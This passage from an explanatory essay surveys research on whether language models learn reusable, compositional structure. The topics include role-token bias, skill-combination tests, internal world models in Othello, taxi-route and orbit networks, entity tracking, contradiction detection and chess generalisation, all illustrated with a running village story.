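| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0 | 500 tokens or more | close to 100 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5 | 10 | 95 |

The second row concerns what Li and Webb call role-token bias. Suppose that in training "lamp" and "spoon" occur only as A, and "river" and "cloud" only as B. If the network learns which words belong to which role, it can tell that the pattern is ABA when the third word is "lamp", without comparing "lamp" with the first word. Networks trained this way were almost perfect on new prompts of the same kind, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the shortcut.

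Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that "river" and "cloud" occurred only as A. The networks failed this test when the vocabulary had 100 tokens and every token had been tied to one role in training. They passed it with a larger vocabulary, even if every token had been tied to one role. This is probably because one comparison that works for all words is easier to learn than a separate fact about each of thousands of words, which fits the preference for simple solutions discussed earlier.

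Stories can have role-token bias too. If princesses in the training texts were always victims and dragons always robbers, a model could do well without tracking who robbed whom. It would then get the roles wrong in a story where a princess robs someone. Ordinary names such as Anna are probably less prone to this bias because they occur in many roles.

The design of the network mattered little. Li and Webb removed several features of the Transformer that had seemed useful for handling symbols, and flip rates stayed at 90 per cent or above on average. Even a network without attention reached 100 per cent, although it took about twice as many training steps to solve the task. But the type of network made a large difference with the artificial languages of Mészáros and colleagues, so this result may not extend to every kind of rule.

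A second task required the network to connect names with properties. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the right continuation is "tall". Networks solved this by giving each name and its property a common internal label. A network would also need such labels to keep Ines's stones apart from Teo's in a story. The flip rate again fell, from 100 to 44 per cent, when each token always had the same role.

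These experiments show why interventions are useful. Two networks can have the same accuracy even though one compares words and the other has learned a list. Behaviour can reveal the difference only if a researcher thinks of the right test, such as reversing the roles. An intervention changes a suspected internal quantity directly and shows whether the answer depends on it, but the network may also be able to reach the answer another way. Removing heads may also break something else that the task requires, so researchers need to compare the results with those of removing other heads.

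### How prediction could separate reusable parts

None of this explains why learning to predict tokens should divide a problem into parts that a network can reuse. Jianyu Zhang, Bottou and colleagues proposed an answer in *Memory Mosaics* (2024). A memory mosaic is a network of many small memories. Each memory stores past cases and uses similar ones to predict what comes next.

The paper gives the example of three moons that orbit a planet and repeat their movements every three, four and five nights. A single memory of the whole sky would need 60 nights of observations before the pattern repeated. Three memories, one for each moon, would need only five nights, and could then predict arrangements of the moons that nobody has observed. Training that rewards good predictions early in a sequence should therefore favour separate memories. The paper calls this predictive disentanglement.

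A network could similarly learn to treat the count of Ines's stones separately from the weather and her quarrel with Teo. Memory mosaics matched or beat Transformers on medium-sized language tasks, so the idea isn't limited to toy examples. But their design makes the separation easier to see than it is in an ordinary Transformer, and it is still a conjecture that chatbots divide stories this way.

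### Too many combinations to practise

Reusable parts matter because combinations multiply so quickly. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, assume that understanding a passage takes several skills, such as working out whom "they" refers to and knowing that demonstrations can turn violent. A thousand skills give

(1000 · 999 · 998 · 997 · 996) / 120 ≈ 8 × 10¹²

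different sets of five. A collection of ten trillion tokens contains 10¹¹ passages of 100 tokens. If each passage used five skills, the collection could cover at most 1.2 per cent of the sets, so a model that handled even a tenth of them would have to manage many that it had never practised.

The argument depends on how many skills a passage uses. A passage with ten skills contains 252 sets of five, and 10¹¹ such passages could in principle cover every set of five. They could again cover at most about 1.5 per cent of the sets of six. In practice, coverage would be lower, because common skills would occur together repeatedly and many rare sets would never occur.

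Arora and Goyal also derive how quickly models should get better at combining skills as they grow. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of passages and a larger model on 5 per cent. If the passages are joined in random pairs, the larger model makes mistakes on at most 10 per cent of the joined passages. In the theory, each joined passage uses random pairs of skills, so the larger model has the same guarantee for pairs of skills as the smaller one had for single skills. Under the scaling laws they cite, making a model about ten times larger, with more data to match, halves the relevant part of its loss.

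The derivation assumes that the skills for each passage are drawn independently and at random. More importantly for fiction, Arora and Goyal state that their measure of competence does not cover texts from a different distribution. Their theorem could explain why a model handles new combinations of skills in ordinary text, but it does not guarantee that the model will do so in text far from its training data.

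### Tests of combined skills

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) based their *Skill-Mix* test on this counting argument. They picked random sets of skills from a list of 101 and asked a model to show every skill in a set in a few sentences on a random topic. One request was for a passage about duelling that included self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote about a duellist who was as sure of winning as of an object falling to the ground, and who would blame any defeat on uneven ground. When the researchers tried some four-skill requests themselves, each took them more than seven minutes.

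GPT-4's best of three attempts got full marks on 94 per cent of pairs of skills, 52 per cent of sets of four and 36 per cent of sets of five. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters got full marks on 28 per cent of pairs and almost none of the larger sets. A stricter version of the test excluded common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text mentioned it by name, which reduced GPT-4's score on sets of five to 12 per cent.

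Yu and colleagues then estimated how many of these combinations GPT-4 could have seen. They put the average frequency of a skill at no more than 0.0144 per sentence, the frequency of a topic at no more than 0.0022, and the size of a public web collection at no more than 5 × 10¹⁰ sentences. If skills occur independently, the expected number of sentences with a given topic and five given skills is at most

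0.0144⁵ · 0.0022 · 5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 0.07.

So at most about 7% of the combinations should occur in the collection, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. Even if it had succeeded on every combination in the collection, more than a third of its successes would have been on combinations that don't occur there.

This is decent evidence that GPT-4 could combine skills in new ways. But Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills, and the true number could be much higher if skills tend to occur together. They also had to use a substitute for GPT-4's private training data, and GPT-4 graded its own answers. The test is easier than a long story in one respect, because a metaphor and a syllogism can appear together without affecting each other, whereas what Ines can do in the village depends on whom she has promised and how many stones she is carrying.

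Newer studies test whether models can learn to combine skills. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) trained small models on about 14,000 short texts that each used one to three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The main test used reasoning, physical knowledge and other skills that the models had practised singly but never together. After training, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters combined three skills successfully 37 per cent of the time, up from 4 per cent. Training on single skills alone left it at 5 per cent, so the gain came from practice at combining them. With five skills, it still succeeded only 2 per cent of the time.

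Small models do worse when a task needs a skill they have never learned. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a four-billion-parameter model learned to program simulations of bouncing objects. It solved 60 to 70 per cent of the problems for some unfamiliar combinations, such as moving boxes with gravity, but almost none of the problems with a new kind of motion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that models transferred poorly to tasks that required an untrained skill. Teaching the component skills first can help. In one experiment in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model scored 37 per cent on the hardest test when it learned these skills before practising combinations by trial and error, and 10 per cent when it learned directly from worked examples of the combinations.

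A model that has learned each skill a problem needs may still struggle to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter model often solved more than 69 per cent of problems that needed one mathematical skill, but struggled when problems needed two. The arrangement of the steps can also matter. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine given numbers to reach a target. The models could use unfamiliar arrangements of the calculation, but they remained unreliable when most of it was nested on the right, as in 9 − (8 ÷ (1 + 3)).

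### When learned parts do not fit together

Models can fail badly when they have to combine skills they learned separately. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers left the model unchanged and trained a short block of numbers for each skill, which they put in front of the input. One skill shifts a string of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning 66473782 into 66747328. When the researchers put both blocks in front of the input together, none of the seven models tested averaged more than 7.6 per cent accuracy. When the model wrote out the first result and then applied the second skill to it, accuracy was between 88 and 100 per cent.

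Training a skill alongside its partner solved the problem, but only for that partner. In the smallest model, pairs trained together reached a median accuracy of 98.0 per cent. This fell to 12.7 per cent when the researchers replaced the partner with another block that had learned the same operation and worked well alone. An earlier study, *Skill Neologisms* (2026), had more success combining two separately learned forms of argument in short texts, with high accuracy on both.

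Song and colleagues' interchangeable induction heads developed together in one training run, which probably favored a shared format, whereas nothing favored one when the blocks were trained separately. The abilities a chatbot needs for the village story mostly come from the same training, so these failures may be less common there. The success with written intermediate results fits Wan and Chen's finding that structured notes reduced contradictions in long stories.

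### A rule or a good imitation of one

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, think results like these can make networks look more rule-governed than they are. They argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses has the same structure as the process that generated the data. By this they mean that the representation's parts and operations must correspond to those of the process for every permitted input, not just for inputs like the training examples.

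The simplest example is the function x². A common type of network builds its predictions from straight pieces. If it learns x² from values of x between −3 and 3, it can fit the curve closely in that range, but beyond 3 it continues in roughly a straight line. At x = 6 it predicts about 27, but the correct value is 36. The same type of network can learn |x| exactly because that function consists of two straight pieces.

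Suppose a model stores Paris, France and Europe as points on a line at 1, 3 and 5, and stores "is in" as a step of 2. Two steps from Paris lead to Europe, but only because the three points are conveniently placed. The model doesn't have the general rule that if x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z. If it has no point for Kyoto, it can't take the first step to Japan, let alone the second to Asia. A program that had the rule could conclude that Kyoto is in Asia from just the facts that Kyoto is in Japan and Japan is in Asia.

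This accurately describes models that fit a separate point for each person or place. Rocha and colleagues limit the claim to such models and acknowledge that other networks can apply a rule to new entities. A language model doesn't need a stored point for every possible character, because it can spell an unfamiliar name with familiar tokens and use facts about the character from the prompt. An induction head can complete "Drasp Venny" without having stored anything about the merchant. However, every token in Song and colleagues' copying tests and in Li and Webb's tests had also been available in training. Those experiments show that a network can handle familiar tokens in new arrangements and roles, which is easier than handling a token that was never in its training data.

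Rocha and colleagues would object that attention still relies on fitted comparisons, which may go wrong far from the training data. The traces of particular words that Yang and colleagues found in the role labels support this objection. But a network can choose the right word without an exact calculation. If its approximate calculation scores "two" well above "three", the sentence will have the right number of stones.

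Rocha and colleagues reply to such arguments that the boundary between two answers is also fitted, so picking the best answer doesn't make the calculation exact. That is true, but they also say that their criterion isn't about accuracy, so a model can fail it and still write a coherent story. The fourth step can therefore use an approximation instead of an exact rule, provided it stays reliable far from the training data. Its reliability there has to be measured, because neither good performance on familiar text nor the presence of the right attention heads guarantees it.

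### From small networks to chatbots

Researchers can control every training example for a small network, which nobody can do for a chatbot trained on much of the web, but the findings only partly carry over to large models. Song and colleagues found induction heads in their tiny network and in models of up to 70 billion parameters, so that mechanism is clearly not limited to small networks. Li and Webb's networks developed symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama 3 70B, but not the other two kinds of head found in that model. Instead, they applied the rule by gradually rotating the representations of the two candidate words until the right one was in the position the network uses for its answer. Networks that recognise a rule in the same way can therefore apply it differently.

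Size may also affect which solution a network finds first. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, Li and Webb's standard network, which had 86 million parameters, first solved the task with a statistical shortcut and developed the symbolic mechanism much later. A network with half a million parameters developed the symbolic mechanism directly, apparently because it lacked the capacity for the shortcut. A very large model has ample capacity for shortcuts, but its training texts also contain far more words, names and rules, which should make shortcuts less useful. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger for fiction.

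Researchers could test this in an open model by writing pairs of requests that differ only in whether keeping a promise removes a stone or adds one. They could then average the model's activity over many requests of each kind and swap the averages, as Li and Webb did. If the swap also changed what happens to a baker the requests never mentioned, the model would be using an internal version of the rule that doesn't depend on who made the promise.

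## Whether the model keeps track of the story's world

Suppose Ines locks the honey shed and gives Teo the key. Teo lends it to Bram, who rides off to the coast. That evening a jar bursts inside the shed, and Ines has to break the lock. Breaking it makes sense only because Bram has the key and is gone. A writer who lost track of either fact might have sent Ines to ask Teo or Bram for the key.

Keeping track of such facts is the job of a situation model, a term from the psychology of reading. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, describe it as a network of semantic and causal relations that connects the text with what the reader already knows. For the story of the key, it would have to change like this:

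| Sentence | Who has the key | Where Bram is | How Ines can get into the shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines locks the shed and gives Teo the key. | Teo | In the village | Ask Teo |
| Teo lends the key to Bram. | Bram | In the village | Ask Bram |
| Bram rides off to the coast. | Bram | Away | Break the lock |

The second sentence replaces Teo with Bram, because a key has only one holder, and changes nothing else. The third takes the key out of the village without mentioning it. The information in the last column is not in the text and depends on general knowledge about locks. People seem to keep such a record. Experiments in the 1990s found that readers notice at once when a sentence conflicts with a much earlier one, even if it fits the sentences around it.

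A language model might write a consistent story without keeping a running record of the story's world. The earlier text stays available while it writes, so it could look up the relevant facts whenever it needs them. Researchers can't tell which it does from its output alone, so they examine its internal activity.

### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some fact about a text from a network's internal activity. If h is the list of numbers at one position in the text, the simplest probe for "Bram has the key" computes w · h + b and predicts yes if the result is positive. Researchers fit w and b on some stories and test the probe on others. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but the network may never use it, in which case changing that information would not change what the network writes.

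Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by intervening, as in the experiments on roles and fillers. They might subtract from h the direction that stands for "Teo has the key" and add the one for "Bram has the key". If the network then writes that Ines goes to Bram, although the text gave the key to Teo, the edited activity must have influenced the sentence.

Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas used both methods in 2021 on two early Transformers, BART and T5. Probes could read the current properties of the things in a text from the networks' activity, and editing that activity changed what the networks wrote in predictable ways. Soon afterwards, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and turn over their opponent's. The network never received the rules or a picture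 of the board, but a probe could still read the colour of the disc on each square. When the researchers changed a disc's colour in the network's activity, its predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board.

These older results established that next-token training can produce a record of a hidden state, and that the network uses this record. Results from chess models are less encouraging. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and played each against an attacker that always chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. In ordinary test games, models trained on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time. But against most of the 24 models, the attacker forced an illegal move in nearly every game. One of the most robust models, trained on 16 million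 human games, made an illegal move in about 39 per cent of games with familiar openings and in 86 per cent of games that began with 60 random moves.

A probe could read the board from these models too, but the board seemed to have little influence on their moves. Another attack provoked the models into making illegal moves. In the models trained on the three largest collections, at least four in five of these moves were illegal even on the board the probe read. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board had no causal role in most of the models. They probed only the last layer, though, so the models may have used the board in earlier layers.

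### The taxi network's map

Legal moves are weak evidence that a network keeps track of anything. In a hypothetical game, players drop discs into seven columns, each a thousand discs high, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions without keeping any record of the board.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue for stricter tests, using Transformers they trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route was written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. If two routes lead to the same junction and have the same destination, a network with a proper map should allow the same continuations after both. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and probes identified the current junction more than 90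 per cent of the time. But the best network, trained on 91 million random walks, scored only 50 per cent on the test of continuations. Two others, trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, scored 10 and 5 per cent.

The researchers then drew the map that the best network's routes implied. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Adding random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional slips didn't seem to explain the distortions. The network completed 99 per cent of its routes without detours, but only 51 per cent when the researchers forced it to take its least likely legal turn three-quarters of the time. The network trained on shortest routes completed only 6 per cent when they forced one turn in ten.

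For two years this was among the best evidence that a network could perform well without a coherent picture of its world. Then Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the random-walk network. At 99.6 per cent of junctions, they could read the taxi's current position from the network correctly at least nine times in ten. They also changed that position within the network to a different junction, one turn from the destination. The network then made the correct turn from the new junction in 93 per cent of 200 trials, compared with none without the edit and 8 per cent when the edit used random junctions.

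The network made mistakes because it lost track of its location. It stores about 4,500 junctions as overlapping directions in a much smaller space, so activity for one junction partly activates others. On long rides that are still far from their destination, the signal for the true junction weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can overtake it. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at another junction but not at the true one. Such positions made up 0.1 per cent of the ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent of those in the test that produced the strange map. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. With detours, the success rate rose from 63 to 72 per cent, so many rides still failed.

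The new analysis overturns the 2024 conclusion only for the random-walk network. In the two trained on shorter routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read just 13 and 17 per cent of junctions equally reliably. Varied training data seems to explain the difference.

A story-writing model could fail in the same way as the random-walk network. It might have learned the rule about promises but apply it to the wrong person, so that when Bram makes a promise, the stone lands in Ines's pocket. A reader would see only a broken rule and might wrongly conclude that the model had never learned it.

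### Predicting orbits without gravity

A situation model also has to include causes, and a network can predict very well without learning them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers.

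Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the formulas didn't include the distance, and one of those three was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The search did find Newton's law for a comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

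In the same study, Vafa and colleagues took networks trained on Othello and fine-tuned them to draw the board. The networks often put discs of the wrong colour on some squares, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such a network often recovers only "enough of" the board to work out the next move. One would expect this from training that rewards only correct next tokens.

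Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits partly to how the network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens, and nothing indicated that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues instead gave Transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the training inputs to keep errors from building up. The Transformers that could use a long stretch of past positions fitted an ellipse to the planet's path, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. Those that could use only the most recent positions developed internal quantities that matched Newton's forces.

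Both solutions predict ordinary orbits, but the ellipse no longer predicts the orbit if a second sun is added. A rule the user has just invented can change a familiar plot just as drastically.

### Looking back instead of updating

Stories name their characters and objects, which gives a language model another way to keep track of them. In 2023, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced a test in which a model reads what seven boxes contain and how the contents change, then completes a sentence about one box. Some models could follow several changes, especially those also trained on program code. By November 2025, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) had reported in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 and Llama 3 tracked states in three tasks of this general kind, especially when they wrote out their reasoning. Earlier models often started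 well but failed after several steps.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) investigated how models keep track of objects. They trained one set of probes to read the location of every object just before CodeLlama-13B gave its answer. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 12 per cent. Other probes, which only had to decide whether an object was in the box the model was asked about, were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The model therefore seemed to gather the facts about a box when it had to complete a sentence about it, rather than keep an up-to-date inventory of all the boxes.

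The way it handled removals was cruder. A sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" put a mark on the jar that made the model less likely to name it later, whichever box the question was about. In the original test this worked, because each object occurred only once. Tang and colleagues predicted from it that models would fail in three new situations:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B wrongly leaves the object out (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) |
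|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it, then asks about the box that does | 84 | 49 |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one of them | 56 | 27 |
| The text takes a peach out of one box and later puts it in another | 62 | 1 |

Erasing the mark from the network's activity brought the hat back in about 60 per cent of the failures, which is good evidence that the mark caused many of them. After a story says that Teo no longer has the key, such a model might continue as if no one else could have it. The larger model almost never made the third mistake, so the shortcut doesn't have the same effect in every model.

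Models can also keep track of a swap without changing their record of the original facts. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used texts in which, for example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and then R and S exchange their contents. Experiments that copied activity from one prompt into another suggest that the model keeps the original pairs, rather than updating them at once so that R goes with the sock. When asked about R, it looks up S instead and finds the sock. In one model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89 per cent of the questions correctly. Random sets of 38 heads answered 34 per cent correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among three objects.

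The model can therefore look back at the context instead of storing some of the story's state, just as a person with the book open needn't remember who has the key. (Attention draws on what the network computed at the earlier words, which may include more than the words themselves.) Looking back is easiest when each handover names the new holder, because the model only has to find the latest one. If forty villagers stand in a circle and keep passing whatever they hold to the left, no sentence names the person who ends up with the key. The network then has to combine all the passes in a limited number of layers, or write down intermediate results. This is probably one reason written reasoning helps with these tasks.

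### A vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

De Langis and colleagues tested whether models notice when a story contradicts itself. They used 25 pairs of short stories, most of which psychologists had written for experiments with human readers. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both versions, but she is a strict vegetarian in one and never worries about her diet in the other. The researchers trained probes on six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

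The probes told the two versions apart 80 to 96 per cent of the time right after the contradictory sentence, but only 60 to 82 per cent of the time at the end of the story. The models' own ratings of each story's coherence, from 1 to 7, reflected even less of the difference. Four of the six models rated the contradictory stories less than one point below the others on average, and the largest gap was 1.66 points. Two of the models wrote out their reasoning first, but this did not reliably help, and one of them described it as odd that a character exercised before and after a walk.

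De Langis and colleagues point out that even though the signal fades, the information may remain at the contradictory sentence, where attention could still reach it. That would fit what Tang and colleagues found with the boxes.

A third version of each story explained the contradiction away. In one, Mary's friend had overheard people talking about a vegetarian and mistakenly thought they meant Mary. The probes could hardly distinguish these stories from the contradictory ones, with accuracies between 41 and 64 per cent. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models respond to events that are unexpected given how stories usually go, and do not build a situation model.

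Their results don't fit this explanation neatly either. If the probes had detected surprise, they should have distinguished the explained stories from the ordinary ones, where the cheeseburger is no surprise. They did so correctly only 43 to 54 per cent of the time. The signal may be a mixture of surprise and contradiction, but 25 pairs of stories are too few to tell.

The models also tended to be more sensitive to events that clashed with a setting, such as a rainstorm in the desert, than to behaviour that clashed with a character's habits. Human reading times showed no such difference. A model can assign the rainstorm a low probability because of what it has learned about deserts in general, but it can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from this story.

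### Sally waves

A usual pattern can override a fact stated in the story. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon, who worked at a company that used language models to write fiction, wrote a story with GPT-3 in which Sally has no arms. The narrator runs past John, Sarah and Billy, who each wave hello. When the narrator reaches Sally, GPT-3 wrote that she waved too. It gave "waved" a probability of only 35 per cent, so the missing arms may have had some influence.

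A model can take a fact into account and still contradict it, because each word's probability depends on several influences. Suppose three friends have waved, which favours Sally waving too by 20 to 1, but she has no arms, which counts against it by 10 to 1. If the model just multiplies these odds, they still favour her waving by 2 to 1. To get the story right, the model must rule out waving because she has no arms, however many friends have waved.

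GPT-5's low rate of contradictions indicates that newer chatbots seldom make such mistakes in ordinary stories. But in those stories a strong pattern rarely conflicts with a fact about one character, so the low rate doesn't show that the problem is gone. The missing hat and the vegetarian's cheeseburger suggest that related weaknesses persist in open models released between 2023 and 2025. Neither study tested the most capable chatbots of 2026.

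### Planning a rhyme

A writer also has to prepare for later sentences. If Ines is going to break the lock, somebody must first take the key away. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares in this way when it writes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before the word "rabbit" appeared, activity in the model that represented it was already influencing the line. When the researchers changed this activity, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

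Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model is planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes the text before it so that the word fits. Predicting a model's future output with a probe is not enough to show planning, because a probe could also predict the output of a program that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on without planning anything.

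Researchers tested open Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When the largest had to complete a sentence about someone who handles financial records, its internal activity for "accountant" led it to write "an" instead of "a". The models did less well with couplets. When the researchers changed the activity for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words before it led up to it no better than the original words had. These models seem to choose a rhyming sound early but rarely build the line towards it.

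Planning improved with model size, so the difference from Claude is not surprising. Even Claude's example covers only one line of verse, a much shorter span than planting a clue in chapter 3 for use in chapter 30.

### World model, partial tracking or heuristics

A full world model would keep every relevant fact up to date and support any task that depends on them. CodeLlama's missing inventory and the orbit network's five laws of gravity are evidence that those two networks lack such a model. They don't rule out a full world model in much larger networks, but a story can be coherent without one.

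At the other extreme, a model might have only heuristics, such as "friends wave back" and "payment ends the burden". That would explain Sally, but it doesn't explain the interventions well. Beckmann and colleagues edited the taxi's position and found that, at 94 per cent of the junctions they could test, the network usually made the correct turn. Heuristics alone would be unlikely to respond so consistently to the same kind of edit. Knowing what people usually keep in boxes doesn't help in the box tests either, because the pairings are arbitrary.

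The evidence best fits the view that language models track the story's world only in part. They compute some of the facts needed to predict the next words, often by referring back to earlier text, and they also use shortcuts that worked well enough in training. The mark on removed objects is one such shortcut within a mechanism that otherwise tracks objects fairly well, so tracking and heuristics aren't sharply distinct.

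Partial tracking is enough for the argument from fiction wherever it brings the right facts together at the right moment. The fourth step requires structure that works on new material, such as the ability to look up who holds a key in an unfamiliar story. Partial tracking is most likely to fail when a fact follows from several sentences but none of them states it. To work out that Ines can't get the key, a model has to find that Bram has it and then that Bram has left. If a chatbot first writes in its notes that the key is on its way to the coast, it then needs to look up only that fact.

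## How far the learned structure reaches outside fiction

Unlike stories, chess and mathematics have definite answers, so researchers can use them to check whether a model's text stays correct, and not just fluent, far from its training data. Chatbots that played well from familiar chess positions broke the rules in strange ones, yet a few months later language models were proving theorems that nobody had proved before.

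### From known openings to random boards

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked five models for the strongest move in each of 1,500 positions. They couldn't see the models' training data, so they estimated how familiar a position was from how likely it was to arise in human play. A third of the positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. Another third were reached by ten random legal moves from each side, and none appeared in the database. For the rest, a program scattered the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side over the board, producing positions that would hardly ever arise in a game.

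The chess program Stockfish then measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. The maximum was 1,000, which was also the penalty for an illegal move. The table shows results for the two newest models at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Position | Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves (%) | Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves (%) | Claude Opus 4.6, average loss |
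|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2 | 14 | 2.2 | 35 |
| After random moves | 8.2 | 207 | 17.0 | 434 |
| Randomly placed pieces | 51.6 | 729 | 72.0 | 830 |

With little or no reasoning, the other three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5) each chose an illegal move in at least 70 per cent of the random positions. Even their legal moves in these positions were no better than legal moves picked at random.

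Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence. A random position may be harder to play well, but a bishop moves diagonally on every board, so a program that had fully learned the rules shouldn't break them more often when the pieces are in unusual places.

The study didn't match the positions for the number of legal moves, which makes the comparison less exact. Scattered pieces probably attack a king more often than pieces in an opening do, and a player in check has few legal moves, so a careless move is more likely to be illegal. The study also counted unreadable answers as illegal, and these made up 14.4 per cent of Claude's answers, or nearly half of its illegal total. The overall pattern still held when the researchers used a second notation that the models had also supplied. Nobody tested people on the same boards.

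The chess network of Mészáros and colleagues, trained only on chess, followed the rules on unfamiliar boards much more reliably than the chatbots did. Although its boards were less chaotic, its success suggests that the Transformer architecture doesn't prevent a model from applying chess rules to strange boards. The chatbots may just not have learned the rules thoroughly, because hardly any of their training text depends on them.

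With moderate written reasoning, GPT-5's average loss in the random positions fell from roughly 850 to 299. Each illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, so at most 30 per cent of its moves were illegal. It wrote about 17,000 tokens per random position, compared with 3,400 per familiar one.

Pleiss and colleagues draw a pessimistic conclusion from this, because the relative improvement was smallest in the random positions. The loss there rose from about 16 times the loss in familiar positions to about 25 times when the model reasoned more. They suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised. But the same figures can support a more hopeful reading, because reasoning reduced the loss by about 550 points per move in the random positions and by only about 40 in the familiar ones, where the loss was already small. With more reasoning, the model also made less than half as many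 illegal moves in the random positions, which no one has written about. That would be unlikely if reasoning only helped it retrieve memorised positions faster.

### Familiar steps in a new order

Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues gave a bleaker account of chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained small Transformers from scratch on puzzles that applied two operations to strings of letters. One operation replaced each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, and the other moved the letters along the string. They then changed the task, length or format of the prompts.

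The models that Zhao and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on familiar puzzles but almost always failed on some new combinations of the same operations. They still wrote tidy steps, but these often led to a wrong answer. A small amount of further training on the new kind of puzzle restored most of the lost accuracy. Zhao and colleagues concluded that this step-by-step reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and fails outside them.

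One objection is that these models were tiny and trained only on letter puzzles, without the variety that helped Li and Webb's networks develop a general mechanism. One would expect a network that has learned only two operations to memorise patterns, so its failure is weak evidence about a model trained on much of the web.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, work out conditions under which reasoning should carry over to new problems. They assume that a model has practised every kind of step in a chain, though never the whole chain. The same predictor makes every step, and the text in front of it always contains everything the next step requires. For Ines, such a chain might look like this:

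| Step | Stones before | Event | Stones after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Ines mends the ladder, as promised | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | She promises Bram a jar of honey | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | She promises the baker the same jar | 4 |

The model's notes would also have to contain the village's rule and the events still to come. No training text contains this chain, but each step only adds or subtracts one.

Let eᵢ be the probability that step i goes wrong when everything before it is right. If the final count is wrong, some step must have been the first to go wrong, so

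P(wrong answer) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T,

where T is the number of steps. With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, three steps fail at most 3 per cent of the time and nine steps at most 9 per cent. The theorem of Liang and colleagues has the same form, but uses the training loss instead of the error rate:

loss on the whole task ≤ (B · k / log 2) × (sum of the losses on the steps).

Here k is the number of tokens written per step and B is the largest possible loss on one token. The factor in front of the sum doesn't depend on T, although the sum grows with every step.

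Estimating the step losses from limited data also adds an error proportional to √(T/n), where T is the number of steps in the chain and n is the number of training examples per step. If the chain becomes four times as long, this error doubles unless each step also has four times as many examples. The error grows this slowly because one predictor learns from the examples of all the steps together.

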